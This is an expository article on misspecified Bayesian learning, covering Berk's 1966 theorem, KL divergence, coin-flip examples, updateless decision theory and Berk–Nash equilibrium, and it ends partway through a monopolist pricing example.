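# Misspecified Bayesian learning, Berk–Nash equilibrium and agents that never revise their prior

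## Priors, wrong models and three kinds of agent

Misspecified Bayesian learning is learning by the ordinary rules of probability when every theory the learner considers is false. Statisticians studied it first, and a theorem that Berk published in 1966 describes where such a learner's beliefs settle. Economists took up the subject because people and firms use wrong models of their surroundings. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, attribute these models to biases, such as overconfidence or the neglect of correlations, and to deliberate simplification by agents who find the true environment too complex to represent. By their account, economists came close to the idea in the 1970s (Kirman, in 1975, modelled firms that hold erroneous theories of their environment) but did not connect it to Berk's statistics. Esponda and Pouzo had made that connection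 in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014). In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, an agent's behaviour is optimal given its beliefs, and those beliefs fit the data that this behaviour produces as well as the agent's theories allow.

A separate line of work in decision theory studies an agent that never revises its starting beliefs. This "updateless" agent uses those beliefs to choose a complete plan, then carries it out. Decision theorists proposed it for reasons unrelated to wrong models, but it raises a worry when the model is wrong, because a wrong model can be corrected only by evidence, if at all.

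### Hypotheses, priors and Bayes' rule

A hypothesis here is a complete probabilistic description of how observations arise. For example, "This coin lands heads with chance 0.6 on every flip, independently of the other flips" is a hypothesis, but "This coin favours heads" is too vague because it doesn't fix the probability of any particular run of flips. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the observations the agent actually made.

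An agent's credence in a hypothesis is its degree of belief, between 0 and 1, and its prior is the set of credences it has before the evidence comes in. Credences guide action. In a betting example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, an agent with credence 0.6 in a claim should find it acceptable to pay $60 for a ticket that returns $100 if the claim is true. The entry calls this a toy version of the link, and someone who hates gambling may refuse the ticket without believing anything different, but it is good enough for coin tosses and small stakes.

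When evidence arrives, the standard norm is conditionalization. The agent drops to zero its credence in every possibility that the evidence rules out, then scales up what remains by a common factor until the total is 1 again. If the possibilities are pairs, each made of a hypothesis and a run of observations, Bayes' rule follows. It is easiest to use in the odds form that Arbital's *Bayes' rule* sets out:

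posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the likelihood of one hypothesis divided by that of the other. When the observations are independent, the overall ratio is the product of the ratios for each observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* treats this comparison as the most basic rule of the Bayesian scheme. The rule ranks hypotheses against each other but does not check whether any of them is good.

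An agent watches a coin and allows for only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.25 or that it is 0.6. Each head multiplies the odds of 0.6 against 0.25 by 0.6/0.25 = 2.4, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.75 ≈ 0.533. A head and a tail together multiply them by 1.28, so the odds of 0.6 gradually rise over a run with equal numbers of each.

### When the truth is not on the list

The coin is fair, so the true chance is 0.5. The agent's model set, meaning all the hypotheses to which its prior gives weight, is {0.25, 0.6}. A model set is correctly specified if it contains the true process and misspecified if it does not, so this one is misspecified. Economists call the model set the agent's subjective model. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, a player's model is likewise misspecified, roughly, when it leaves out the true distribution.

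Conditionalization cannot fix this, because it only rescales credences, and a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. The agent also never meets a contradiction that would make it suspicious, since both of its hypotheses allow every finite sequence of heads and tails, including ten thousand flips with half landing heads. An outside observer would by then find it obvious that the chance of heads is 0.5, but the agents in most of this literature never ask whether the answer lies outside their list. Esponda and Pouzo find that assumption natural when an agent doesn't recognise its own bias, and less natural when it knows its model is an approximation.

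A misspecified model set is a different fault from a bad prior. An agent that gives the true chance of 0.5 a prior probability of one in a million has a terrible prior but a correctly specified model set. The prior odds against the truth are finite, so enough flips will overcome them.

### How wrong is a wrong hypothesis?

Some false hypotheses fit better than others, and the measure of misfit that matters for Bayesian learning is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average advantage in log-likelihood, per observation, that the true process has over the hypothesis. If q(Y) is the true probability of an observation Y and q_h(Y) is its probability under hypothesis h, then

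KL(truth ‖ h) = the average of ln [q(Y) / q_h(Y)], with Y drawn from the truth.

The divergence is zero when the hypothesis matches the truth and positive otherwise. For a coin with true chance p and hypothesised chance h, it becomes

KL(p ‖ h) = p·ln(p/h) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − h)).

With p = 0.5 the agent's two hypotheses come out as follows:

KL(0.5 ‖ 0.25) = 0.5·ln(2) + 0.5·ln(0.667) = 0.1438

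KL(0.5 ‖ 0.6) = 0.5·ln(0.833) + 0.5·ln(1.25) = 0.0204

The divergences are in nats because they use natural logarithms. The hypothesis 0.6 has the smaller divergence, so it is the best fit in the model set. In Esponda and Pouzo's version of the case, the agent also allows for 0.3 and 0.9, and 0.6 is still the best fit.

Suppose five of ten flips land heads. A fair coin produces that exact run with probability 0.000977, a 0.6 coin with probability 0.000796 and a 0.25 coin with probability 0.000232. The fair coin, which is the true model, is 1.23 times as likely to produce the run as the 0.6 coin (e raised to ten times 0.0204) and 4.21 times as likely as the 0.25 coin (e raised to ten times 0.1438). These differences compound with more flips, but the agent with one part in a million on the truth, and nearly everything else on 0.6, would need about 680 flips on average to give the two equal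 weight (the logarithm of a million, 13.8, divided by 0.0204).

KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, depends on the order of its arguments. KL(0.25 ‖ 0.5) is 0.1308, while KL(0.5 ‖ 0.25) is 0.1438. The numerically closer hypothesis may also be the worse fit. If the true chance of heads is 0.75, a hypothesis of 0.95 is closer to it than a hypothesis of 0.5, but its divergence is larger, at 0.2251 against 0.1308. The 0.95 hypothesis fits worse because it gives tails a probability of 0.05 when the true probability is 0.25, and the logarithm gives that underestimate a large weight.

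The agent cannot compute any of these divergences, since each needs the true chance. It can compute its own likelihood ratios, in which the true chance cancels out. The log odds of 0.6 against 0.25 grow on average by 0.1234 nats a flip, which is the difference between the two divergences. So Bayes' rule moves the agent, on average, toward the hypothesis that fits the truth better, even though its prior excludes the true one.

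### Three agents, ten flips

Three agents are given the coin, and each starts with the model set {0.25, 0.6} and credence one half in each hypothesis. They all know that after the tenth flip a seller will offer a ticket for 45 cents that pays $1 if the eleventh flip lands heads. By the prior alone, the chance of heads is the average of 0.25 and 0.6, which is 0.425, so the ticket is too expensive.

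The updater revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule after each observation and then acts on the revised beliefs. The frozen-belief agent acts on the same beliefs whatever it observes. The updateless agent chooses a policy, which is a plan that assigns an action to every possible history of observations. It picks the policy with the highest expected value under its prior and follows it.

The flips come out H T T H H T H T T H, five heads in ten. The updater's odds on 0.6 rise and fall, and after the third flip it leans towards 0.25. The odds end at 1.28 to the fifth power, about 3.4 to 1, so the updater has a credence of 0.77 in 0.6 and gives the next flip a 0.52 chance of heads.

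| Agent | What it does with the ten flips | Its weight on 0.6 afterwards | Ticket at 45 cents | Ticket had there been four heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updater | Revises its odds after each flip | 0.77 | Buys | Declines |
| Frozen-belief agent | Nothing | 0.50 | Declines | Declines |
| Updateless agent | Looks up what its policy prescribes for this run | 0.50, used only to rank policies | Buys | Declines |

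The updateless agent's weights stay fixed, like those of the frozen-belief agent, but its decision still depends on the flips. A policy assigns "buy" or "decline" to each of the 1,024 possible runs of ten flips. Under the prior, always declining is worth nothing, always buying loses 2.5 cents on average, and buying only after five or more heads gains about 5.5 cents on average. If the chance of heads is 0.6, the agent sees that many heads 83 per cent of the time and gains 15 cents on average when it buys. If the chance is 0.25, it sees them 8 per cent of the time and loses 20 cents on average when it buys. No policy does better under this prior, so the updateless agent adopts it.

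Since the coin is fair, a ticket at 45 cents is a good buy, but the frozen-belief agent doesn't buy it. This price makes the other two agents look somewhat better than they are, because they would also buy at 51 cents and lose a cent on average.

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which introduced the updateless agent, makes the same point with an urn of five red and five white balls. The agent must give a probability of red before each draw, under a logarithmic score. It looks for the function from past draws to predictions that scores best on average over all the orders in which the balls might come out. The best function returns the share of red among the remaining balls. In Dai's sample run the first two balls are red, and the predictions are 0.5, 0.444 and 0.375. The agent never revises a credence. But the example assumes that the agent knows what is in the urn, so it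 is evidence that fixed weights can reproduce Bayesian prediction when the model set is right, and it leaves the misspecified case open.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the procedure out formally. Before any input arrives, the agent computes for every mapping f from inputs to outputs

EU(f) = the sum over outcomes E of M(f, E) × U(E),

where M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to outcome E if it implements f, and U(E) is how much it values that outcome. It finds the f with the highest total. When an input comes, it returns whatever that f prescribes, and provided it remembers its choice it never needs another calculation of expected utility.

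### Two ways to keep a prior

"Never revises its prior" thus describes two agents that behave quite differently. The frozen-belief agent ignores the data. The updateless agent judges plans by a fixed prior, its evaluation prior, but those plans may depend on the data in as much detail as it likes.

By ignoring evidence, the frozen-belief agent also disregards much of what its prior contains. A prior over complete hypotheses determines the probability of every sequence of eleven flips, so it also determines the probability of heads on the eleventh flip given five heads in the first ten. That probability is 0.52, the same as the updater's, and it was fixed before the first flip. The frozen-belief agent still uses 0.425, which was right only for an agent that had seen no flips.

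An updateless agent acts the same way as an updater in the coin case, but the motive for updatelessness is dynamic consistency, meaning that an agent later still wants to carry out the plan it judged best at the start. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, defines the optimal agent as the one with the best mapping from observations to actions according to its prior beliefs, and contrasts it with agents that choose the best current action according to their posterior beliefs. In some thought experiments, of which counterfactual mugging is the best known, an agent that acts on its posterior refuses a deal that it would have accepted beforehand.

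A smaller case from the same page has a cross-branch payoff, meaning that what the agent earns after one outcome depends on what it would have done after another. Someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20, but the agent gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. Under Dai's first version of the theory, the agent chose each action separately, using the prior, and could take the $10, depending on what it expected itself to do in the other case. Under his corrected version, the agent chooses the whole policy at once and always takes the $20. The ticket had no cross-branch payoff, because what the agent earned after a given run of flips depended only on what it did after that run.

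Evidence moves the updater with a false model set towards the least wrong model in that set, but the frozen-belief agent keeps half its weight on 0.25 however long the coin goes on landing heads half the time. The updateless agent is the hard case because it has the same false model set and fixed weights as the frozen-belief agent, yet over ten flips it bought the ticket exactly when the updater did. The question is how far that agreement extends, and what happens to the correction when payoffs in one branch depend on choices in another.

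## Berk's theorem: where a wrong model's beliefs settle

After ten flips of the fair coin, the updater with the model set {0.25, 0.6} had a credence of 0.77 in 0.6. With more flips, that credence climbs towards 1, although 0.6 is false. Berk (1966) proved a general theorem that covers this case in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. It applies to independent observations from one fixed process that the agent can watch but not influence.

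As observations accumulate, the agent's posterior (its credences after updating) comes to put practically all its weight on the best-fitting hypotheses, the members of the model set with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Berk called the set of best-fitting hypotheses the asymptotic carrier. "Carrier" is an older word for the support of a distribution, the region where its probability lies.

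The asymptotic carrier depends on the model, the carrier of the prior and the actual distribution of the observations. The prior therefore affects where the posterior ends up only through the hypotheses it admits, not through how it weights them. When the model is correct, the asymptotic carrier contains only the truth, and the posterior concentrates on it. When the model is wrong, the asymptotic carrier may contain several hypotheses, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles on a fixed division of weight among them.

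### What the theorem assumes

Esponda and Pouzo prove a modern version of the theorem under three conditions, besides the independence of the observations.

The set of hypotheses must be closed and bounded. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only probabilities of heads strictly above 0.5. A probability of 0.51 fits well, 0.501 fits better, and no member of the set fits best. The posterior concentrates ever closer to 0.5, which the agent has excluded.

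The probabilities must also vary continuously across hypotheses, and the ratio between an observation's true probability and its probability under any hypothesis must stay within bounds. The bound rules out a hypothesis such as "the coin never lands heads", whose divergence from a fair coin is infinite. With a coin, that hypothesis would be harmless because the first head eliminates it, but the bound lets one argument cover all the hypotheses.

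Finally, the prior density must stay above some positive number everywhere on the set, though the prior may still be very lopsided.

### The proof, step by step

The proof starts from Bayes' rule in an unusual form. Divide the likelihood of every hypothesis by the likelihood of the true process. The common factor cancels, so the posterior doesn't change, but each hypothesis now carries a running total of its misfit:

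posterior weight of h after t observations ∝ prior weight of h × exp(−S_t(h)),

where S_t(h) = the sum over the t observations of ln [q(Y_i) / q_h(Y_i)].

Since S_t(h) depends on q, the formula is an outside observer's description of what the agent's arithmetic amounts to.

Each term in S_t(h) is an independent draw of the same quantity, and the average of that quantity is, by definition, the KL divergence. By the law of large numbers S_t(h)/t therefore converges to KL(truth ‖ h), and after many observations

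posterior weight of h ≈ constant × prior weight of h × exp(−t × KL(truth ‖ h)).

With a finite list of hypotheses, that is nearly the whole argument. With infinitely many, each hypothesis's average still converges, but perhaps not at the same pace, so at every moment some poor hypothesis might happen to fit the data so far. The continuity and boundedness conditions prevent this by forcing all the averages to converge together.

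Now take a closed set C of hypotheses that contains none of the best fits, and let ρ be the KL gap:

ρ = (smallest divergence in C) − (smallest divergence in the whole model set).

Before normalisation, the total weight on C shrinks at least as fast as exp(−t × (smallest divergence overall + ρ)), while the weight near the best fit shrinks roughly as exp(−t × smallest divergence overall). The posterior weight of C is at most the ratio of the two, in which the smallest divergence cancels, leaving roughly exp(−tρ). So the speed at which beliefs settle depends on how much better the best hypothesis fits than its rivals, regardless of whether it fits almost perfectly or hardly at all.

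The denominator of that ratio depends on the prior, and it collapses if the prior puts no weight near the best fit. Suppose an agent considers probabilities of heads from 0.6 to 0.9, but its prior gives no weight to those below 0.7. If the coin is fair, the best-fitting hypothesis is 0.6, with a divergence of 0.0204 nats per flip. The agent's beliefs settle on 0.7 instead, with a divergence of 0.0872, because updating cannot raise a weight of zero. Berk's set therefore depends on the carrier of the prior, the range of hypotheses to which it gives weight, which here starts at 0.7.

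Esponda and Pouzo state the outcome as a bound. For any such set C there is a finite constant L with

posterior weight of C after t observations ≤ L × exp(−t × (ρ − o(1))),

where o(1) stands for a random quantity that goes to zero with probability one. Their sketch of the proof in fact yields only half the gap in the exponent, since it counts in the denominator every hypothesis whose divergence lies within ρ/2 of the best. The shortfall is easy to repair. Counting only the hypotheses within a tenth of the gap gives nine tenths of the rate, and narrower bands bring the rate as close to ρ as one likes. The price is a larger constant, because L is one over the prior weight of the band, and a narrow band holds less of it. For a finite list the best-fitting hypothesis has a prior weight of its own and the full gap holds at once.

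### Ninety-nine to one on the wrong side

In the coin example, an updater who starts with odds of 99 to 1 on 0.25 against 0.6 has initial log odds of ln 99 ≈ 4.595 on 0.25. On a typical path, these fall by an average of 0.1234 nats per flip, the gap between the two divergences. The odds are even after about 4.595/0.1234 ≈ 37 flips, and after 100 flips they are 99 × exp(−12.34), or about 0.0004.

"Typical" here means a run with equal numbers of heads and tails. A head lowers the log odds on 0.25 by 0.875 and a tail raises them by 0.629. After 37 flips, the standard deviation of the total change is about 4.6 nats, as large as the expected change. Some updaters will therefore reach even odds well before that, while others will be about as confident in 0.25 after 37 flips as they were at the start.

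| Flips | Odds on 0.25 against 0.6, with half the flips heads | Chance that the updater still favours 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 |
| 10 | 28.8 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 8.4 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.0004 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.000000002 | 0.03 |

The last column depends only on the number of heads, because the order of the flips doesn't affect the odds. After 100 flips, the updater still favours 0.25 if 44 or fewer landed heads. Over many flips, the dividing line approaches a 0.418 share of heads, where the two hypotheses fit equally well. A fair coin's share settles at 0.5, above that line, so the updater eventually favours 0.6 despite the prior.

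A more extreme prior delays this only in proportion to the logarithm of its odds. If the prior odds are a million to one on 0.25, the posterior odds become even after about 112 flips instead of 37. Overcoming the same prior odds took about 680 flips when the choice was between 0.6 and the true chance of 0.5, because the gap in Kullback–Leibler divergence there is only a sixth as large.

### When two hypotheses fit equally well

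Berk's example of beliefs that never settle also uses a coin. The coin is fair, but the agent considers only two probabilities of heads, 0.25 and 0.75. Both have the same divergence from 0.5, so the exponential argument doesn't imply that beliefs will concentrate on either one.

Each head multiplies the odds of 0.75 against 0.25 by 3 and each tail divides them by 3. After any number of flips, then,

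odds on 0.75 = prior odds × 3^(heads − tails).

The difference between heads and tails is a random walk that moves up or down one step with equal probability. With probability one, it visits every integer infinitely often, so the updater's credence in 0.75 repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 1 and then to 0. Esponda and Pouzo point out that the prior makes no difference to this. Prior odds of a million to one shift the walk's starting point by between 12 and 13 steps, a distance it eventually covers.

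An agent with two equally good hypotheses rarely has credence near one half in each. If a coin is fair but the agent considers only the hypotheses that the chance of heads is 0.25 or 0.75, then after 10,000 flips the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by around 80, which makes the odds about 10^38 to 1 in favour of one hypothesis. An agent that started at even odds has more than 99.8 per cent of its credence on one hypothesis in about 96 per cent of runs of that length. At almost any moment the agent is practically certain of one hypothesis, but which one changes over time, so its forecast for heads is usually close to 0.25 or 0.75.

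Bunke and Milhaud (1998), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes Estimates under Possibly Incorrect Models*, found the same behaviour in a model with a continuous range of hypotheses. Their hypotheses are normal distributions whose variance depends on the mean, for instance mean θ and variance 1 + θ². The data have mean 0 and a larger variance than the model allows at that mean. If the true variance is 4, the best fits are θ = √2 and θ = −√2, because the model can approach the true variance only by moving its mean away from 0. The posterior fluctuates between the two forever, and its mean comes arbitrarily close to every value between them, though nearly all those values are bad fits. The maximum likelihood estimate, which picks the hypothesis under which the data are most probable, always ends up near one of the two best fits, but it too may jump between them.

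A small change in the coin's true chance breaks an exact tie. If the true chance were 0.501, the agent's belief would eventually settle on 0.75. But the evidence would favor 0.75 by only about 0.002 nats per flip on average, while each flip would shift it by about 1.1 nats in one direction or the other, so the agent would first swing between near-certainty in each value for hundreds of thousands of flips.

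### Why Doob's theorem doesn't apply

Doob's martingale convergence theorem (1953) seems to imply that the swinging agent's beliefs must settle. A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. Doob proved that a bounded martingale converges with probability one. A Bayesian's credences lie between 0 and 1, and they form a martingale according to the agent's own probabilities, since an agent that expected to be more confident tomorrow ought to be more confident today.

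The updater with equal credences in 0.25 and 0.6 would raise its credence in 0.6 to 0.706 after a head and lower it to 0.348 after a tail. It gives heads a probability of 0.425, so it expects tomorrow's credence to be 0.425 × 0.706 + 0.575 × 0.348 = 0.5, the same as today's. But the coin is fair, so the true average of tomorrow's credence is 0.527. Under the process that actually produces the flips, the credence drifts upward on average and is not a martingale.

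Doob's theorem therefore guarantees convergence with probability one, where the probability is an average over the agent's hypotheses, weighted by its own prior. If one of those hypotheses is true, the guarantee carries over to the real process, with an exception discussed below. If they are all false, it need not carry over. The agent that allows only for 0.25 and 0.75 is certain that the share of heads will approach one of those two numbers and that its beliefs will converge. If the coin is fair, the share approaches one half with probability one, an outcome to which the agent gives probability zero, and its beliefs never converge.

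Even when an agent's model is correct, Doob's argument covers every hypothesis except perhaps a set with prior probability zero. If the list of hypotheses is finite and each has positive weight, that set is empty. Under a smooth prior over all chances between 0 and 1, each single chance has prior probability zero, so the theorem doesn't rule out that the actual one is in the set. Esponda and Pouzo trace the way around both difficulties to work by Schwartz in 1965, which calculates how the posterior behaves under the true process. Berk's proof takes this approach, as does the study of maximum likelihood under wrong models. White showed in 1982 that maximum likelihood estimates converge to the same best-fitting hypotheses, so this convergence comes from the likelihood and doesn't depend on having a prior.

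### Larger model sets

Later work is mostly about how far Berk's conclusion extends from a list of two coins to the models that statisticians use. Berk's second paper, *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970), gave conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point, again without assuming that the model is correct. He looked in particular at exponential models, which include the normal, Poisson and coin-flip distributions in their standard forms, and found them well behaved under mild assumptions.

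Bunke and Milhaud explain why in their discussion of that family. Whatever the true process, the best-fitting member is unique and matches the true average of the quantity the model tracks. For example, an agent that fits a Poisson distribution to counts ends up with the right mean. But a Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, so if the real counts vary more than that, the agent will never learn the true variance.

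Bunke and Milhaud's main theorem strengthens Berk's conclusion that the posterior weight outside any neighbourhood of the best fits goes to zero. Even a shrinking weight can move the posterior average a long way if it falls on hypotheses that are further and further away. For example, a weight of one in a thousand on a parameter value of a million shifts the average by a thousand. Bunke and Milhaud proved that the posterior's average distance from the best-fitting set also goes to zero, as does the average of any positive power of that distance. Estimates computed from the posterior, such as its mean, therefore converge to the best fit whenever there is only one. They had to assume more than Berk did, including that hypotheses very far out overlap less and less with the truth, and they describe Berk's assumptions as somewhat weaker but more implicit than their own. Their method settled a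 case that Berk had left open in 1970, a model built on the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean.

A harder extension is to model sets that no finite number of parameters can describe, such as all smooth curves that might relate one variable to another. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that the posterior still gathers around the hypothesis closest to the truth in KL divergence, and they bounded how fast. Their theorem gives a radius ε_n that shrinks as the number of observations n grows, and the posterior weight further from the best fit than a constant multiple of ε_n goes to zero. Two conditions determine how small the radius can be:

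- the prior must give the hypotheses within about ε_n² of the smallest divergence a weight of at least exp(−L n ε_n²), for some constant L;
- it must be possible to cover the hypotheses at any larger distance from the best fit with at most exp(n ε_n²) pieces, each of which the data can reliably tell apart from the best fit.

The prior condition is a quantitative version of the one in Berk's proof. The covering condition limits the number of pieces in the model set. The probability that any one piece looks good by chance falls exponentially with n, but if there are too many pieces, at least one probably will. Beliefs therefore settle more slowly when the model set is richer.

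One of their applications is to regression, the fitting of a curve to scattered data. Suppose an agent has a suitable prior over curves and assumes that the scatter around the curve follows a normal distribution, when in fact it follows some other one. Its posterior still converges to the right curve, even though all its hypotheses are false, because the wrong assumption about the scatter doesn't distort the estimate of the curve.

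Such an agent can get its own margin of error wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, showed that the posterior in a smooth model with finitely many parameters approaches a normal distribution that has the right centre but may have the wrong width. Their example is an agent that estimates a mean and assumes that each observation has a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation is really 3, the agent's 95 per cent credible interval contains the true mean only about 49 per cent of the time. With more data the interval shrinks towards the true mean, but it stays a third as wide as it should be, so the 49 per cent figure doesn't improve. If the true standard deviation is below 1, the interval is too wide.

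The prior must put weight near the best fit for beliefs to concentrate there, but this is not always enough. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the prior meets the usual requirement but concentration needs further assumptions. The requirement is also harder to meet than it looks in infinite-dimensional models. Esponda and Pouzo cite Diaconis and Freedman's 1986 examples of priors that put weight near every hypothesis, in one natural sense of closeness, but none on the hypotheses very close to the truth in KL divergence.

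However, the review *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022) reports simulations in which posteriors concentrate around the best mixture of hypotheses rather than the best single hypothesis. The model sets in these simulations were not convex, meaning that they left out some mixtures of their own members. Under Esponda and Pouzo's assumptions, this cannot happen in the limit when one hypothesis fits best. So the simulations must either break one of those assumptions or use samples too small for the posterior to have approached its limit, which would be a warning to anyone with a finite amount of data.

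### How partial the correction is

The data correct the division of weight inside the model set. Suppose two updaters watch the same fair coin and both allow for 0.25 and 0.6, but one starts with odds of 99 to 1 on 0.25 and the other with 99 to 1 on 0.6. Each flip multiplies both updaters' odds by the same ratio, so the second's odds on 0.6 always remain 9,801 times the first's, and in that sense the evidence never erases the prior. But about 74 flips are enough to shift the odds by that factor, so the first updater is always about 74 flips behind the second. After 500 flips both have practically all their credence on 0.6, which statisticians describe as the data washing out the prior.

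Updating does not add models to the set. After 1,000 flips, a fair coin is around 700 million times as likely as the 0.6 coin to have produced a typical run, but this does not affect the updater's odds, because they compare only models in the set and the fair coin is not one of them.

More data can make the updater's forecast worse. A credence of 0.714 in 0.6 and 0.286 in 0.25 gives heads a chance of 0.5, which is correct even though both hypotheses are false. After ten flips, the updater that started at even odds forecasts heads at 0.52. After 100 flips, half of them heads, its odds on 0.6 are above 200,000 to 1 and its forecast is 0.6. Bayes' rule shifts credence toward the single hypothesis that best explains all the data, and neither hypothesis here forecasts as well as the agent's earlier mixture of the two.

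Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, studied an agent that avoids this by updating slowly. After each observation it moves only part of the way from its present credences to those Bayes' rule prescribes, and that fraction shrinks as observations accumulate, for example as 1/n. They proved that for a finite list of hypotheses this agent's forecasts converge to the best-fitting mixture.

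The coin example shows why the agent's credence in 0.6 settles at 0.714. From there, Bayes' rule would move it to 0.857 after a head and 0.571 after a tail. With a fair coin these average 0.714, so the agent's small steps towards them cancel out on average. The full Bayesian takes the whole step each time. Its long-run odds depend on the average change in their logarithm, which favours 0.6 at every credence.

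In effect, the sluggish agent's model set includes every mixture of the hypotheses on its list, but this larger set has limits too. If the coin's true chance were 0.7, the closest mixture of 0.25 and 0.6 would be 0.6 itself, and the sluggish agent would end up where the updater does. Forecasting better is also different from identifying the true hypothesis, which may matter more to an agent that wants to know which of several causes is at work. Better forecasts may not lead to better decisions either, since KL divergence measures log-likelihood rather than money.

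Because updating can't take agents outside their model sets, agents with different model sets can learn from the same data and move further apart. Suppose two agents watch flips of a fair coin. One thinks the probability of heads is either 0.25 or 0.6, the other thinks it is either 0.4 or 0.75, and each starts by giving its two values equal probability. Their first forecasts are 0.425 and 0.575, a difference of 0.15. After many flips, the first is practically certain of 0.6 and the second of 0.4, so their forecasts differ by about 0.2.

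## Berk–Nash equilibrium: when actions shape the data

In Berk's theorem the agent's actions do not affect what it observes, so the best-fitting hypothesis is the same whatever the agent does. A shop that sets prices, however, observes only its sales at the price it charges. If all of its hypotheses are false, the one that best fits its sales at a low price may fit its sales at a high price badly, so the best fit depends on the price. The price in turn depends on the shop's beliefs, which Bayes' rule moves towards the best fit.

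Economists studied parts of this feedback loop for decades before anyone combined them. Esponda and Pouzo start their history with Hahn, who in 1973 described equilibrium as a state in which new data no longer lead agents to revise their theories. In the same year Arrow and Green distinguished the true game from the game the players believe they are playing. They asked whether learning could lead to an equilibrium in which the whole distribution of outcomes, not only its mean, matched what the players expected, but they did not prove that such an equilibrium exists. Around 1990 game theorists developed self-confirming equilibrium, in which players are right about everything they observe but may be wrong about the results of actions they never try. In 1991 Nyarko studied a monopolist who has a wrong model of demand and whose price never settles, and later authors have used this example as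 a test case.

### The definition

*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (*Econometrica*, 2016) builds the concept from an objective game and a subjective model.

The objective game describes the true environment, including the players, their possible actions, the possible states of the world and the true probabilities of those states. Each round begins with a random draw of a state and a private signal for each player. Players see their own signals and then choose their actions simultaneously. Each player then observes a consequence, which depends on the state and everyone's actions, and earns a payoff that depends on her own action and that consequence. For example, a monopolist's pricing problem is a game with one player and no signals, in which the state is a random shock to demand, the action is a price and the consequence is the quantity sold.

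A strategy σ gives the probability of each action after each signal. It covers a single round, whereas a policy covers whole histories. The true probabilities and everyone's strategies together determine Q_σ(y | s, x), the true distribution of consequences y for a player who has seen signal s and taken action x.

The subjective model is the player's model set. In the coin example, a hypothesis only had to give the chance of heads, but here each hypothesis θ must give a distribution Q_θ(y | s, x) over consequences y for every signal s and every action x, including actions the player never takes. The player doesn't need a theory of what produces the consequences, and she may not know that other players exist.

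The measure of misfit is the KL divergence again, now weighted by how often each situation comes up:

K(σ, θ) = the sum over all s and x of p(s) × σ(x | s) × KL(Q_σ(· | s, x) ‖ Q_θ(· | s, x)),

where p(s) is the probability of signal s. The weights come from Bayes' rule and not from any choice by the theorist. A player who takes action x in a tenth of her rounds gets a tenth of her evidence from x, so the misfit at x enters her accumulated log odds with a weight of a tenth. An action she never takes has weight zero. Her beliefs about it are then free, except where her model set ties them to what she believes about the actions she does take.

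Let Θ(σ) be the set of hypotheses with the smallest K(σ, θ). A strategy profile σ is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if every player has some belief μ, a distribution of credence over her hypotheses, that meets two conditions:

1. Optimality: every action she takes with positive probability maximises her expected payoff under μ, given her signal.
2. Belief restriction: μ gives weight only to hypotheses in Θ(σ).

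Nash equilibrium has the same optimality condition but requires correct beliefs in place of best-fitting ones.

A single player with correct beliefs can work out the best action and take it, so she needs no equilibrium concept. She does need one if her set of models excludes the true model, because her strategy σ must then be optimal given a belief that fits the data σ itself produces.

### A monopolist with the wrong demand curve

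The monopolist has no costs and can charge 2 or 10. On average it sells 34 units at a price of 2 and 2 units at a price of 10, with a normally distributed shock of variance 1 around each average. It believes that average demand is α − β × price, with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. The line 42 − 4 × price fits average demand exactly at both prices, but its intercept and slope are both outside the monopolist's ranges.

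For two normal distributions with variance 1, the KL divergence is half the squared difference between their means. If the monopolist charges 10 in a share s of rounds and 2 in the rest, the weighted divergence is

K = ½(1 − s)(34 − (α − 2β))² + ½s(2 − (α − 10β))².

The monopolist expects revenue of 2(α − 2β) at the low price and 10(α − 10β) at the high one. The second exceeds the first by 8α − 96β, so the monopolist prefers a price of 10 when α > 12β and a price of 2 when α < 12β.

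Suppose the monopolist always charges 2. The second term of K is then zero, and a perfect fit requires α − 2β = 34. Within the permitted ranges, only α = 40 and β = 3 satisfy this. With these values, the monopolist expects to sell 10 units at a price of 10 and earn 100, more than the 68 it earns at a price of 2. It would therefore raise its price, so always charging 2 is not an equilibrium.

If the monopolist always charges 10, every line with α − 10β = 2 and β between 3.1 and 3.5 fits perfectly. On all these lines the advantage of the high price is 16 − 16β, which is negative. The monopolist earns 20 a round and believes it could earn between 53.6 and 60 at the low price, so it wants to cut its price whatever probabilities it assigns to these lines.

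Any equilibrium must therefore use both prices, and the monopolist must be indifferent between them, which requires α = 12β. When s is small, the best fit has the intercept at its ceiling, since the true line has an even higher one. With α fixed at 40, K becomes

½(1 − s)(2β − 6)² + ½s(10β − 38)².

Setting its derivative with respect to β to zero gives β = (3 + 92s)/(1 + 24s). At α = 40, the monopolist is indifferent between the two prices when β = 40/12 = 10/3, and solving (3 + 92s)/(1 + 24s) = 10/3 gives s = 1/36. The monopolist therefore charges 10 with probability 1/36 and 2 with probability 35/36, and it believes that the intercept is 40 and the slope is 10/3.

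| Share of rounds at price 10 | Best-fitting demand line | Expected revenue at 2 | Expected revenue at 10 | Preferred price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 − 3 × price | 68 | 100 | 10 |
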